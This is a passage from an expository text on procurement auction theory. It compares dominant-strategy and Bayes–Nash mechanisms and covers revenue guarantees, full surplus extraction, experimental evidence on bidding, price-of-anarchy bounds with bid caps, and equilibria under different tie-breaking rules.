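When costs are uniform between 10 and 20, the virtual cost is 2c − 10, so A, B and C have virtual costs of 10, 14 and 20. The buyer wants to hire the supplier with the lowest virtual cost, provided the job is worth at least that much. Regularity requires that a supplier with the lowest virtual cost still has it if its actual cost falls. Otherwise a supplier could lose the job because its cost fell, and truthful bidding could not be dominant. The condition can fail if, for example, most suppliers have costs near 10 or near 20, depending on whether they own a new machine.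 Costs of about 15 are then so rare that F(c)/f(c) becomes very large, and a supplier with a cost of 15 can have a higher virtual cost than one with a cost of 20.

The result can be proved by finding one set of beliefs under which no mechanism beats the best dominant-strategy auction, because a mechanism's worst case cannot be better than its performance under those beliefs. Jiangtao Li, in a chapter written with Yi-Chun Chen, gives a general method for constructing such beliefs. Adapted to procurement, the method gives a supplier with cost c the beliefs about its rivals that would be correct if it had learned only that its own cost was c or less. If costs are independent, the supplier learns nothing about its rivals from this, so its beliefs match the true distribution of their costs. The buyer then faces the standard problem with a known distribution, and under regularity a dominant-strategy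 auction is one of the best mechanisms for it.

Li and Chen extend the result to settings where each person's private information is a single number and utility is linear in it. These settings include trade with a seller who has a private cost, which has the same structure as a procurement auction for one job. Li and Chen also cover bidders with private limits on quantity, assuming that bidders can understate those limits but not exaggerate them. Li calls this assumption odd for selling but natural for procurement, where a supplier would face heavy penalties for promising more than it could deliver.

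The result does not hold everywhere. In one of Li and Chen's examples, a broker arranges trade between two people who may each turn out to be the buyer or the seller. The best dominant-strategy mechanism earns the broker 3 on average. Under another mechanism, one trader also reports, if its own valuation is low, how likely it thinks the other's valuation is to be low. The broker then earns at least 4 whatever the traders believe. Roles are fixed in procurement, but Li and Chen find the same failure in an auction where bidders with higher values also have better outside options. This could matter to a buyer of building work if the firms with the lowest costs also have the best alternative contracts.

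Yamashita and Zhu point out that Chung and Ely's verbal and mathematical definitions of the criterion can disagree. Suppose another mechanism earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction under every belief, but the difference is as small as one likes under some beliefs. The dominant-strategy auction then fails the verbal definition but passes the mathematical one, which compares only the lowest levels that revenue can approach.

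### Börgers's side bets

A worst-case criterion ignores how well a mechanism does in other cases. Börgers makes this objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, a comment on Chung and Ely. According to Jiangtao Li, Börgers shows how to construct, for any dominant-strategy mechanism, another mechanism that never yields lower revenue and sometimes yields more. In the new mechanism, the designer invites the participants to bet with one another and charges a small fee for each bet.

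Suppose supplier A thinks supplier C will probably bid above 14, while supplier B thinks C will probably bid below 14. The buyer runs a second-price auction and also offers A and B a bet on C's bid, for a fee of 0.10 each. A and B can't change the result of the bet through their own bids, and C has no stake in it, so all three still do best to bid their costs. The buyer gains 0.20 if A and B accept the bet and loses nothing if they decline. A has no dominant strategy for the bet, because whether it should accept depends on what it believes about C's bid.

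Li gives two replies, both of which Börgers acknowledges. First, if A and B could bet privately, they would have no reason to pay the buyer a fee. Second, the objection fails if the designer considers only beliefs that do not lead to speculative bets. Suppliers who share a common prior, for example, would not bet against each other, since each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign of unfavourable information. But the second reply requires restricting the suppliers' beliefs, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

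Li and Chen also defend the worst-case criterion as a minimum requirement. If a dominant-strategy auction fails it, some other mechanism earns more under every possible set of beliefs, so using dominant strategies is hard to justify. On this view, passing the test does not show that the auction is the best choice. Börgers's objection is therefore compatible with Chung and Ely's theorem, but it undermines any claim that a buyer who cares about price must use a DSIC auction. In practice, a public agency might struggle to justify taking a share of bets among its bidders.

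### When the designer does not know the distribution

Chung and Ely's seller knows how values are distributed but not what bidders believe. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (October 2026), Bachrach, Chen and colleagues assume that the seller does not know the distribution, only one or two averages. A mechanism's guarantee is the lowest expected revenue it earns under any distribution consistent with those averages.

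The paper compares the most that any dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee with a benchmark. For each possible distribution, it calculates the most a seller could earn if everybody knew that distribution, and the benchmark is the lowest of these amounts. No mechanism can guarantee more, provided bidders always have a way to avoid an expected loss. Bachrach and colleagues prove that dominant-strategy mechanisms reach this benchmark in each of the cases below. Their proofs are for selling, and the middle column gives the procurement equivalent.

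| What the seller knows | What a buyer would know | Auction with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Average highest value | Average lowest cost | Second-price with a randomly drawn reserve (for a buyer, a price ceiling) |
| Average second-highest value | Average second-lowest cost | Standard second-price |
| Both averages | Both averages | Standard second-price if competition is strong enough, otherwise second-price with a random reserve or ceiling |

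In the second case, the seller knows the average second-highest value. A standard second-price auction earns the second-highest value, so its average revenue equals this known average under every possible distribution. To show that no auction can guarantee more, Bachrach and colleagues construct a distribution under which any take-it-or-leave-it price in its range earns the same expected revenue from a single bidder. Even a seller who knew this distribution could earn no more than the average second-highest value.

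To check whether the results carry over to buying, suppose a job is worth 20 to the buyer and costs lie between 0 and 20. A supplier with cost c that does the job with probability x and receives p earns

p − cx = (20 − c)x − (20x − p)

This is also the utility of a bidder who values an item at 20 − c, receives it with probability x and pays 20x − p. The sum of 20x − p over all suppliers is the buyer's profit, just as the sum of the bidders' payments is the seller's revenue. Each selling mechanism therefore has a procurement equivalent with the same incentives, and the theorems apply to the buyer's profit. If the buyer knows only that the second-lowest cost averages 15, a second-price auction gives it an average profit of 5, and no mechanism can guarantee more.

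The translation requires that possible costs run from zero to the value of the job and that the buyer can leave the job undone. The standard second-price auction keeps its guarantee even if the buyer must hire someone, because the auction always results in a hire and the requirement only reduces the number of competing mechanisms. A buyer who must hire can use the highest possible cost in place of the job's value. The random ceiling requires the option to leave the job undone, because the ceiling is sometimes below every supplier's cost.

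The standard auction is much less attractive when the buyer knows only the average lowest cost. With two suppliers and an average lowest cost of 10, it guarantees the buyer a profit of only about 1.72. In the worst case, each supplier's cost is either 0 or 20, and when only one supplier has a cost of 0, the buyer pays it 20 for a job worth 20. The best random ceiling guarantees about 4.19. If the buyer also knew the average second-lowest cost, the standard auction would be best whenever that average was below about 15.81.

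These results hold for values drawn independently from the same distribution. Bachrach and colleagues show that the first two also hold when values are correlated in any way, although the random reserve then needs a different distribution. They present the averages as theoretical benchmarks and do not suggest that real sellers know nothing else. An agency that had run second-price auctions for similar jobs could at least estimate the average second-lowest cost from the prices it had paid.

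The benchmark allows suppliers to share a common prior, so the result does not depend on their being unable to work out their bids. A buyer who does not know the distribution may be unable to guarantee itself more without dominant strategies, which is a different reason for requiring them from the one in Garimidi and colleagues' paper.

### Weaker requirements that spare suppliers some guesswork

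A buyer could also stop requiring dominant strategies but still limit how much suppliers need to think about one another. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, call a mechanism strategically simple if participants can find an optimal choice using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and their confidence that the others will not play dominated strategies. They do not need beliefs about the others' beliefs. Every dominant-strategy mechanism meets this condition because participants need no beliefs about the others at all.

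Börgers and Li's main example is trade between one seller and one buyer, each with a private valuation. If payments must balance and nobody may lose from taking part, the only dominant-strategy mechanisms are posted prices, which the two sides can accept or refuse. In a price-cap mechanism, the seller may lower the price before the buyer decides. Suppose the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer will pay at most 14. At a posted price of 16, they don't trade. Under a cap of 16, a seller who thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 16 would ask for 13, and the buyer would accept. The seller needs a belief about the buyer's limit, but not about what the buyer believes the seller's cost to be.

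A first-price procurement auction is not strategically simple. Even if A is sure that B's cost is 12, B might reasonably bid 12.50 or 17, depending on what it expects from A, and A's best bid is different in each case. The same problem arises in a double auction, where buyer and seller name prices at the same time. Börgers and Li show that strategically simple mechanisms must, roughly speaking, give one participant control over the outcome once everybody's choices are limited to certain options. In one large group of them, one participant chooses among several dominant-strategy mechanisms for the others to play. Strategically simple mechanisms do not need a common prior, but they do not help a supplier that has no idea what its rivals' costs might be.

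Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, relax dominance in a different way. They consider auctions such as eBay's, where people bid at different times and can see some of the earlier bids. When bids are visible, bidding one's cost may not be dominant even under a second-price rule. Suppose a procurement website publishes every bid as it arrives, and C plans to bid 0 if A bids 10 but 15 if A bids 11. A, whose cost is 10, would then do better to bid 11 than 10.

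Few rivals would follow such a plan. In an as-if dominant strategy mechanism, each participant has a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they saw. Any combination of these strategies must also be an ex post equilibrium, so that a more sophisticated participant has no reason to deviate. Nagel and Saitto show that eBay's format, which reveals losing bids but hides the leading one, discloses as much as possible while meeting this condition. In the procurement version, if B saw that A had already bid 10, it would know that it could not win at a profit and might not bid 12. The buyer could then pay A 15, C's bid.

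Nagel and Saitto recommend these mechanisms for people who deal with one another only occasionally. They warn that in repeated interactions such as government procurement, too much transparency may help sophisticated participants collude.

### Whether people play dominant strategies

The argument for DSIC assumes that suppliers will recognize a dominant strategy and use it. Economists have tested this assumption many times in the laboratory, mostly with auctions in which subjects buy an imaginary item. Each subject is shown a private value, and the winner earns their value minus the price.

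Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with groups of five and ten. About three bids in ten were roughly equal to the bidder's value, and about six in ten were higher. In procurement, the equivalent mistake is bidding below cost. If B, with a cost of 12, bids 9 against A's 10, it wins the job, receives 10 and loses 2. The buyer pays less than the theory predicts, but the higher-cost supplier does the work. Experience may not correct the mistake quickly, because B loses money only when the lowest rival bid is between 9 and 12. Otherwise, bidding 9 gives B the same result as bidding 12.

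Some kinds of experience help bidders more than others. In *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, Harstad (2000) found that subjects overbid less in second-price auctions if they had first taken part in rising-price auctions. In *Behavior in Second-Price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers*, Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012) recruited seasoned traders as subjects. Only about a fifth of the bids were truthful, no more than in Kagel and Levin's experiment, but the traders were about as likely to bid too little as too much.

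The format affects how closely people follow their dominant strategies. In the experiment for *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Shengwu Li assigned each group of four to either sealed second-price auctions or rising-price auctions, and bids were much closer to values in the rising-price auctions. He also had groups divide up a set of prizes. In some groups, subjects submitted rankings and a computer chose for them in order of priority. Truthful ranking was dominant, but about 36 percent of these games ended differently from what theory predicted, compared with about 7 percent in groups whose members took turns choosing.

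Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the Clock*, repeated the auction experiment with three intermediate formats to find out why the rising price helped. Bids improved when subjects who had already submitted a sealed bid watched the price rise on a screen, and improved again when they could see rivals drop out. Letting subjects bid as the price rose is the step that makes truthfulness obviously dominant, but it had no significant effect. Nagel and Saitto cite several other experiments in which showing people more of what others had done improved results even though it removed the dominant strategy.

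These findings weaken the claim that a buyer can predict bids when suppliers have a dominant strategy. Bidding in a first-price auction is still difficult, because a supplier must guess its rivals' bids. The findings suggest that a buyer who wants predictable bids should consider how the auction is presented as well as whether it has a dominant strategy, and perhaps choose a falling-price auction over a sealed one. Firms bidding for large contracts may do better than laboratory subjects, because they have more at stake and can pay for advice.

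The same mistakes affect the revenue results, which assume people play their dominant strategies. If suppliers bid below cost, as the students' overbidding would suggest, the buyer pays no more than its guarantee allows, but it may hire a firm that cannot afford to finish the job. If suppliers bid above cost, which is the equivalent of the eBay traders' underbidding, the buyer could pay more than the guarantee allows.

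## Bayes–Nash equilibrium as the other option for private costs

If suppliers with private costs share a probability distribution for one another's costs, a buyer who also knows it can predict their bids from a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The buyer then doesn't need DSIC to predict bids, and insisting on it restricts the choice of auction rules, so it matters how much worse off this restriction leaves the buyer.

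### Private costs as a random draw

Nash equilibrium assumes that the players know what game they are playing. A supplier that does not know its rivals' costs does not know how much they would gain by winning at a given price, so it does not fully know the game. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution, which game theorists call a Bayesian game. The game begins with a chance move that draws every supplier's cost from a distribution that is common knowledge. Each supplier sees only its own cost, and then they all bid. The suppliers now know the rules of the game, including the odds of the draw, and are uncertain only about their rivals' costs.

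Supplier A's bidding plan must include bids even for costs that A knows it does not have, because supplier B does not know A's cost and has to consider what A would bid at each possible cost.

Write W(b) for the probability that a supplier wins with a bid of b, given its rivals' plans and the distribution of their costs. In a first-price procurement auction, the condition for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, as Palazzotto and Cristi (2026), in *At What Cost?*, state it, is that for every supplier, every cost c and every alternative bid b,

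[b(c) − c] × W(b(c)) ≥ [b − c] × W(b)

The equilibrium normally depends on the distribution. According to *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018), a list of plans is an equilibrium under every distribution only if the bids it produces are a Nash equilibrium for every possible combination of costs. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction meets this condition. The first-price plan from the opening example does not, because A would not bid 13.33 if it knew that its rivals' costs were 12 and 15.

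### Deriving the bidding formula

In that example, three suppliers have independent costs, uniform on [10, 20]. Suppose all three follow the same plan b(c), under which a higher cost means a higher bid. A supplier with cost c could bid as if its cost were t. It would win if both rivals' costs were above t, so its expected profit would be

[b(t) − c] × [(20 − t)/10]²

In equilibrium, this must be highest when t equals c. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives

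b′(c)(20 − c)² − 2b(c)(20 − c) = −2c(20 − c)

The left side is the derivative of b(c)(20 − c)². Integrating from c to 20 therefore gives

b(c) = ∫ 2t(20 − t) dt / (20 − c)², with the integral running from c to 20

This is the average of the lower rival cost when both rival costs are above c. Two random costs between c and 20 divide that range into three parts of equal average length, so the lower one is on average a third of the way up:

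b(c) = c + (20 − c)/3

Each supplier thus bids the cost it expects its cheapest rival to have, given that its own cost is the lowest. Its expected profit rises with t until t equals c and falls after that, so no other bid does better.

The integration assumes that b(t)(20 − t)² shrinks to zero as t approaches 20, as it must if the buyer refuses bids above 20. Without a ceiling, all three suppliers could add K/(20 − c)² to their bids, for any positive K, and still be in equilibrium. With K at 1,000, a supplier with a cost of 10 would bid 23.33, and one with a cost of 19 would bid over 1,000. A supplier still wouldn't gain by undercutting, because the lower price would reduce its expected profit by more than the better chance of winning would raise it.

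### What dominant strategies cost when costs are independent

With a ceiling of 20, the first-price and second-price auctions cost the buyer the same on average. The lowest of the three costs averages 12.50, so the average winning bid in the first-price auction is 15. The second-lowest cost, which sets the price in the second-price auction, also averages 15.

Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, prove a much more general result. For any Bayesian mechanism in the standard model with independent private values, there is a dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each participant the same probability of trading and the same expected payment. Both are interim expectations, or averages over the rivals' possible values given the participant's own value. In procurement, a supplier with a cost of 12 would have the same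 chance of winning and the same average payment under both mechanisms.

*On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extends the equivalence to choices among any finite number of alternatives. The equivalence preserves each participant's interim expected utility and the expected social surplus, which in procurement is the value of the work to the buyer minus its social cost. The theorem requires each participant's private information to be a single number, independent of the others', and utility to be linear in that number. A supplier's profit, pᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, is linear in its cost cᵢ, so the theorem also covers a buyer who chooses among several ways of splitting a job.

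Neither result preserves which supplier does the work for each set of costs. Suppose two suppliers have independent costs, uniform on [10, 20], and the buyer hires the lower bidder only if the bids differ by at most 5, because it suspects a mistake when they are further apart. Against a rival that bids 18, a supplier loses with a bid of 12 and wins with 14, so no payment rule makes truthful bidding dominant. Averaged over the rival's costs, however, a supplier's chance of winning under truthful bidding never rises with its own cost. It is 50 percent for costs up to 15 and then falls steadily to zero at 20. Truthful bidding can therefore be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

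The equivalent DSIC mechanism, adapted from an example by Gershkov and colleagues, gives each supplier the same chances by lottery, whatever its rival bids. All the averages stay the same, but outcomes can differ in particular cases. If the costs are 12 and 13, the original mechanism always hires the cheaper supplier, while the DSIC mechanism hires each half the time. A buyer who cares about the outcome in particular cases might not consider the two equivalent.

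The proof relies on a theorem by Gutmann and colleagues. Suppose that, against one rival bid, a supplier's chance of winning rises when its own bid rises. Its chance does not rise on average, so it must fall against some other rival bid. The designer can move a little probability between the two cases so that both changes become smaller while every average stays the same. Each move reduces the average of the squared probabilities. Therefore, among mechanisms with the required averages, the one that minimizes the average of the squares never gives a supplier a better chance of winning for a higher bid.

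The replacement also protects suppliers better. Gershkov and colleagues show that if truthful suppliers expect no loss in the original mechanism, they make no loss in the DSIC version, whatever their rivals' costs are.

The equivalence has limits even with independent costs. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2011) gives a counterexample with three alternatives in which the designer must also preserve each participant's chance of each alternative. This could matter to a buyer who is choosing between a tunnel, a bridge and no crossing and cares which is chosen. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that the equivalence of expected utilities and surplus holds in every such environment only if one number can summarise all relevant differences between participants. A firm with separate labour and material costs that bids for jobs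 using them in different proportions would not meet this condition.

The loss in these cases can be small. Gershkov and colleagues describe a two-unit auction in which each bidder has a separate value for each unit. The best Bayesian mechanism earns about 4.24 and the best dominant-strategy mechanism about 4.22.

### Correlated costs and full extraction

Suppliers' costs are often correlated, for example because they buy the same steel. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows that a seller can sometimes use correlation to earn as much as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. In procurement, the equivalent result would let a buyer pay, on average, no more than the lowest cost.

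Suppose two suppliers each have a cost of 10 or 20, with equal probability, and their costs are the same 75 percent of the time. In a second-price auction, a supplier earns 10 if its cost is 10 and its rival's is 20. Otherwise it earns nothing. A supplier with a cost of 10 has a 25 percent chance of facing a rival with a cost of 20, so it expects to earn 2.50. The buyer pays 16.25 on average, while the lower cost averages 13.75.

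The buyer now adds a side payment that depends only on the rival's bid. Each supplier pays a fee of 3.75 if its rival bids 10 and receives a bonus of 1.25 if its rival bids 20. The side payment has a different expected value for each type of supplier:

- With a cost of 10: 0.75 × (−3.75) + 0.25 × 1.25 = −2.50
- With a cost of 20: 0.25 × (−3.75) + 0.75 × 1.25 = 0

Both types now expect to earn zero, so they are just willing to take part, and the buyer's average payment falls to 13.75. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy because a supplier cannot affect its own side payment.

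Correlation alone therefore does not make DSIC expensive. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Kushnir, 2013) shows that side payments of this kind can match any Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy one that gives participants the same expected utilities and at least as much social surplus. The result requires a full-rank condition, which means that no type's beliefs about the other participants can be a weighted sum of the beliefs of that participant's other types, even with negative weights. The example meets this condition because suppliers with costs of 10 and 20 have different beliefs about their rivals.

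The method also requires suppliers to accept losses. In the example, a supplier with a cost of 10 loses 3.75 whenever its rival has the same cost. If the buyer must always hire the cheapest supplier and truthful suppliers must never lose money, the lowest possible average payment is 15. A supplier with a cost of 10 could bid 20 and, if its rival also bid 20, share the work at that price, so the buyer has to leave it some profit for bidding truthfully. The ban on losses therefore raises the buyer's average payment in this case. Requiring dominant strategies doesn't raise it further, because the minimum is also 15 for Bayesian mechanisms.

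Dominant strategies can be costly when the full-rank condition fails. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, study a single bidder whose value is correlated with a signal that both sides see later. They compare Bayesian mechanisms with mechanisms in which truthful reporting is best whatever the signal turns out to be. One of their examples can be recast for a buyer with a job worth 16 and one possible supplier. The price of steel will later rise or fall, and the supplier is one of three types:

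| Probability of this type | Supplier's cost | Supplier's belief about the price of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | Certain to rise |
| 20% | 14 | Equally likely to rise or fall |
| 40% | 15 | Certain to fall |

If truthful reporting must be best whatever happens to the price of steel, the buyer can do no better than offer 15 in both cases, for a profit of 1. With a Bayesian mechanism, the buyer can offer a choice of two contracts. One pays 15 if the price rises and 13 if it falls, and the other does the reverse. Suppliers with a cost of 15 choose the contract they know will pay 15, while a supplier with a cost of 14 expects exactly 14 from either. The buyer's average profit rises to 1.20. The gap can be much larger with more types. Albert and colleagues construct cases with n types in which the Bayesian mechanism earns at least (n + 1)/4 times as much.

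### Objections to full extraction

Cremer and McLean themselves doubted that their result described real auctions. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists three assumptions that critics blame for the result: bidders care only about their average profit, the auctioneer knows the exact distribution, and the bidders know it too.

The side payments become very large when correlation is weak. If the two suppliers' costs were the same 51 percent of the time instead of 75, the fee would be about 125 and the bonus about 120, for a job that costs at most 20. A small firm could not pay such a fee, and a cautious one would not risk it. In *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Amarante (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

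A small error in the buyer's estimate would also matter. If the costs were actually independent, a supplier with a cost of 20 would lose about 2.45 on average and would not take part. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) requires the mechanism to work for every belief the participants might hold, and finds that full extraction then depends partly on how uncertain the designer is about those beliefs.

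Side payments also make collusion more attractive. Two suppliers with costs of 10 who both bid 20 would each expect to earn 5 from the job and receive a bonus of 1.25. If they bid truthfully, each would lose 3.75.

Another objection is that full extraction may rarely be possible, even in theory. It works only if a supplier's beliefs about its rivals reveal its own cost. If suppliers with costs of 10 and 20 had the same beliefs, any side payment would be worth the same to both, and the buyer could not take the cheaper supplier's profit without driving the other away. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue that earlier studies found full extraction possible for almost every distribution because they considered only restricted families of distributions. According to Kushnir, distributions that permit full extraction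 are rare in the richer families Heifetz and Neeman study. Chen and Xiong later used a different mathematical definition of "typical" and found that a designer can typically extract almost all the surplus.

In *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*, Nishimura (2022) tested these auctions in conditions that should have favoured them. He recruited 150 subjects, told them the distribution of values and had them bid in pairs for 40 rounds. Some pairs played a second-price auction with side payments, in which truthful bidding was dominant. Others played a first-price version in which it was only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Subjects in both groups bid too much. The seller's revenue was 83 percent above the prediction in the second-price version and 24 percent above it in the first-price version. Bidders lost money on average, and Nishimura expects some would have left if the rules had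 allowed it.

He suggests spite as one possible reason for the overbidding, since a higher bid reduced the opponent's side payment. In the procurement example, a supplier that bids 10 instead of 20 makes its rival 5 worse off through the side payment alone. So the full-extraction result is weak evidence that real buyers lose much by insisting on DSIC, although milder uses of correlation might still help them.

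### What Bayes–Nash play does to efficiency

Truthful bids in a second-price auction always give the job to the supplier with the lowest cost. A first-price auction does the same when the suppliers draw their costs from the same distribution and follow the same bidding strategy, in which a higher cost means a higher bid. If the distributions differ, a supplier that expects weak competition may add a large mark-up and lose to a rival with a higher cost.

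For first-price auctions that sell an item, theorists have proved good limits on this kind of loss. Most of the proofs use a method called smoothness. Suppose first that values are known and the highest is 10. If the bidder with that value bid 5, it would either win and earn 5 or lose to a bid of at least 5. Either way, its profit from bidding 5 plus the seller's revenue is at least 5. It earns at least as much in equilibrium, so its equilibrium profit plus the revenue is also at least 5. All the bidders' profits plus the revenue add up to the winner's value, which must therefore be at least 5, half the best possible.

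This argument extends to private values because a bidder can calculate half its own value without knowing anything about its rivals. Averaging the inequality over all possible values gives the same guarantee for Bayes–Nash equilibria. A better choice of alternative bids raises the guarantee from 50 percent to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Jin and Lu raised it to 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent, by analysing the equilibria directly, and showed that no higher guarantee is possible.

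Palazzotto and Cristi explain why smoothness does not carry over to procurement. The social cost equals the buyer's payment minus the suppliers' profits, so a proof needs an upper limit on the payment. Bidders in a selling auction have no reason to bid more than their values, but in procurement a supplier's cost limits only how low it will bid. If the buyer pays 1,000, profits of 990 mean the job cost 10 and profits of 980 mean it cost 20, so a rough estimate of profits is not enough to tell which supplier did the work.

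Without a limit on bids, some equilibria really are inefficient. Let R be the highest possible cost divided by the lowest. Palazzotto and Cristi prove that the price of anarchy, here the ratio of the expected social cost in the worst equilibrium to the expected lowest cost, is then R, the highest it could be in any auction that hires one of the suppliers. Their worst cases are equilibria with known costs, in which bids are so high that differences in cost hardly affect them.

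### Limiting bids

The guarantee for selling auctions can be used here if the buyer refuses bids above H, the highest possible cost. As in the earlier translation from buying to selling, a supplier with cost c becomes a bidder who values an item at H − c. A bid of b becomes a bid of H − b. The lowest bid is then the highest, and the winner's profit is still b − c.

With H at 20, costs of 10, 12 and 15 become values of 10, 8 and 5. Supplier A's bid of 13.33 becomes a bid of 6.67 for an item worth 10, and A earns 3.33 either way. Every equilibrium of the procurement auction therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of a selling auction. Without the ceiling, some transformed bids would be negative, which the selling auction does not allow.

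Jin and Lu's guarantee now applies to the values. The winner's expected value is at least 1 − 1/e² of the expected highest value, so

expected social cost ≤ (1 − 1/e²) × (expected lowest cost) + H/e²

Dividing by the expected lowest cost gives a price of anarchy of at most 1 + (R − 1)/e², and Palazzotto and Cristi show that this bound is tight. The bound still grows linearly with R because the guarantee limits the loss to a fixed fraction of the gap between H and the lowest cost. If H is 100 and the lowest cost is 1, a loss of 13.5 percent of that gap is more than 13 times the lowest cost.

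The buyer can reduce the worst case by setting a lower cap, T, if it has an outside option that costs H, such as doing the work itself. With all costs measured in units of the lowest possible cost, H equals R. If the cheapest supplier's cost is below T, the earlier argument applies with T in place of H, and the ratio is at most 1 + (T − 1)/e². If the cheapest supplier's cost is T or slightly more, the buyer may have to spend R on a job that the supplier could have done for about T, and the ratio is R/T. Lowering the cap reduces the first ratio but raises the second, so the best cap makes them equal. For large R, this cap is about e√R, and the price of anarchy is about √R/e.

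| Rule | Price of anarchy | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on bids | R | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Cap at the highest possible cost | 1 + (R − 1)/e² | 1.14 | 2.22 | 14.40 |
| Best fixed cap, with an outside option | About √R/e for large R | 1.11 | 1.67 | 4.14 |

With costs between 10 and 20, the best cap is about 18, and it improves the guarantee only slightly. A cap helps much more when the buyer is very unsure what the job should cost.

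Japan's national government keeps the cap secret in its construction auctions, and suppliers bid again if every bid exceeds it. Palazzotto and Cristi consider caps that the buyer draws at random and then announces, keeps secret or partly reveals. They prove, under a mild regularity condition, that the price of anarchy is always at least √R/8 if the buyer chooses the method knowing only the range of possible costs. A secret or random cap could therefore improve on the best fixed cap by at most a constant factor.

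## Pure Nash equilibria of first-price auctions with known costs

When costs are known, each supplier needs only a single bid instead of a plan for every cost it might have. Garimidi and colleagues define a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (PNE) as a list of bids b such that, for every supplier i and every alternative bid b′ᵢ ≥ 0,

uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ)

Unlike the DSIC condition, the PNE condition has to hold only for the rival bids in the list. A first-price auction can have one PNE, many or none, depending on the costs and the rules.

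### A single contract

In the opening example, suppliers A, B and C had costs of 10, 12 and 15, and A won at any price from 10 to 12 if the buyer broke ties in favour of the cheapest supplier. No higher price and no other winner is possible in a PNE. At a price of 13, for example, at least one of A and B would lose and could profit by undercutting the winner. At 12 or less, C would make a loss by winning, as would B below 12. At exactly 12, B would break even, but A could profit by undercutting it.

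A market for the job would also clear at any price from 10 to 12, because only supplier A wants the work at prices between those costs. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2011) generalizes this to sellers who auction several items at once, proving that the pure equilibria of such auctions correspond exactly to market-clearing prices and always maximize social welfare.

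The bids below cost that support the lower prices are dominated. B never does worse by bidding 12 instead of 11, and does better whenever 11 would win. If analysts rule out bids below cost, the only remaining price is 12, the same as in the second-price auction.

Even this equilibrium relies on a dominated bid. B earns nothing by bidding 12, whether it wins or loses, while a bid of 13 would earn 1 if A and C bid more than 13. But if B bid 13, A would match it and win the tie, and B would then want to undercut A. Hassidim and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the equivalent selling auction has no pure equilibrium without dominated bids. They defend the second-lowest cost as a prediction by treating it as a limiting case, since bids slightly above 12 are not dominated for B and can be arbitrarily close to 12.

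### When ties remove every equilibrium

Immorlica and colleagues show what happens if the buyer breaks ties at random instead of favouring the cheapest supplier. In their example, A's cost is 1, B's cost is 2, and B has the same positive probability of winning a tie at any bid.

No pair of bids is a PNE. If A bids less than B, A wins but could earn more by moving its bid halfway towards B's. If A's bid equals or exceeds B's, B wins at least some of the time, so B's bid must be at least 2, or B would do better to lose. A can then gain by bidding just under B. For example, if the buyer breaks ties with a coin toss, a tie at 2 gives A an average profit of 0.50, while a bid of 1.99 would earn it 0.99. A bid of 1.995 would earn A still more, and it can always gain by moving closer to 2.

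The problem arises only when a single supplier has the lowest cost. If A and B both had a cost of 1, both could bid 1 and neither could gain by changing its bid. An equilibrium would also exist if the buyer refused all bids above 1.80, since A would bid 1.80 and B could not profitably match it.

One of several ways around the problem is for the buyer to make the tie-breaking rule depend on the tied bid. Suppose A wins ties at rational prices, such as 1.5, and B wins ties at irrational prices, such as √2. Every interval, however short, contains both kinds of price, so the supplier with the lower cost wins ties at some price between the two costs. Both suppliers can bid that price in equilibrium. The buyer does not need to know which supplier has the lower cost. Immorlica and colleagues describe a version of this rule for teams but consider it impractical.

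A more realistic model gives money a smallest unit. If A's cost is 10 and B's is 12, bids are in whole cents and a coin toss breaks ties, then bids of 12.00 by A and 12.01 by B form an equilibrium. A earns 2.00, and would average only about 1.01 if it raised its bid to 12.01. B would still earn nothing if it tied at 12.00. B's bid is above its cost, so this equilibrium does not rely on a dominated bid. Equilibria with lower prices still exist if B bids below its cost, for example with A at 11.49 and B at 11.50.

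Analysts can also keep continuous bids and assume suppliers ignore very small gains. In an ε-equilibrium, no supplier can gain ε or more in profit by changing its bid. If ε is 0.01, A can bid 11.995 against B's 12, because bidding higher could raise its profit by less than 0.005. Hassidim and colleagues show that, as ε shrinks to zero, the limits of these equilibria have the same prices and winners under any tie-breaking rule.

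Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, calls such adjustments unnecessary and misleading. Blume considers two firms that set prices and split the customers equally if their prices match, and finds an equilibrium in which the higher-cost firm randomizes its price. In the procurement example, A bids 12 and B draws its bid uniformly from 12 to 13. If A raised its bid to 12 + t, it would win with probability 1 − t and earn (2 + t)(1 − t) on average, which is less than 2. A therefore stays at 12 and always wins. This gives the usual prediction without a special tie rule or a dominated bid, but the equilibrium is mixed.

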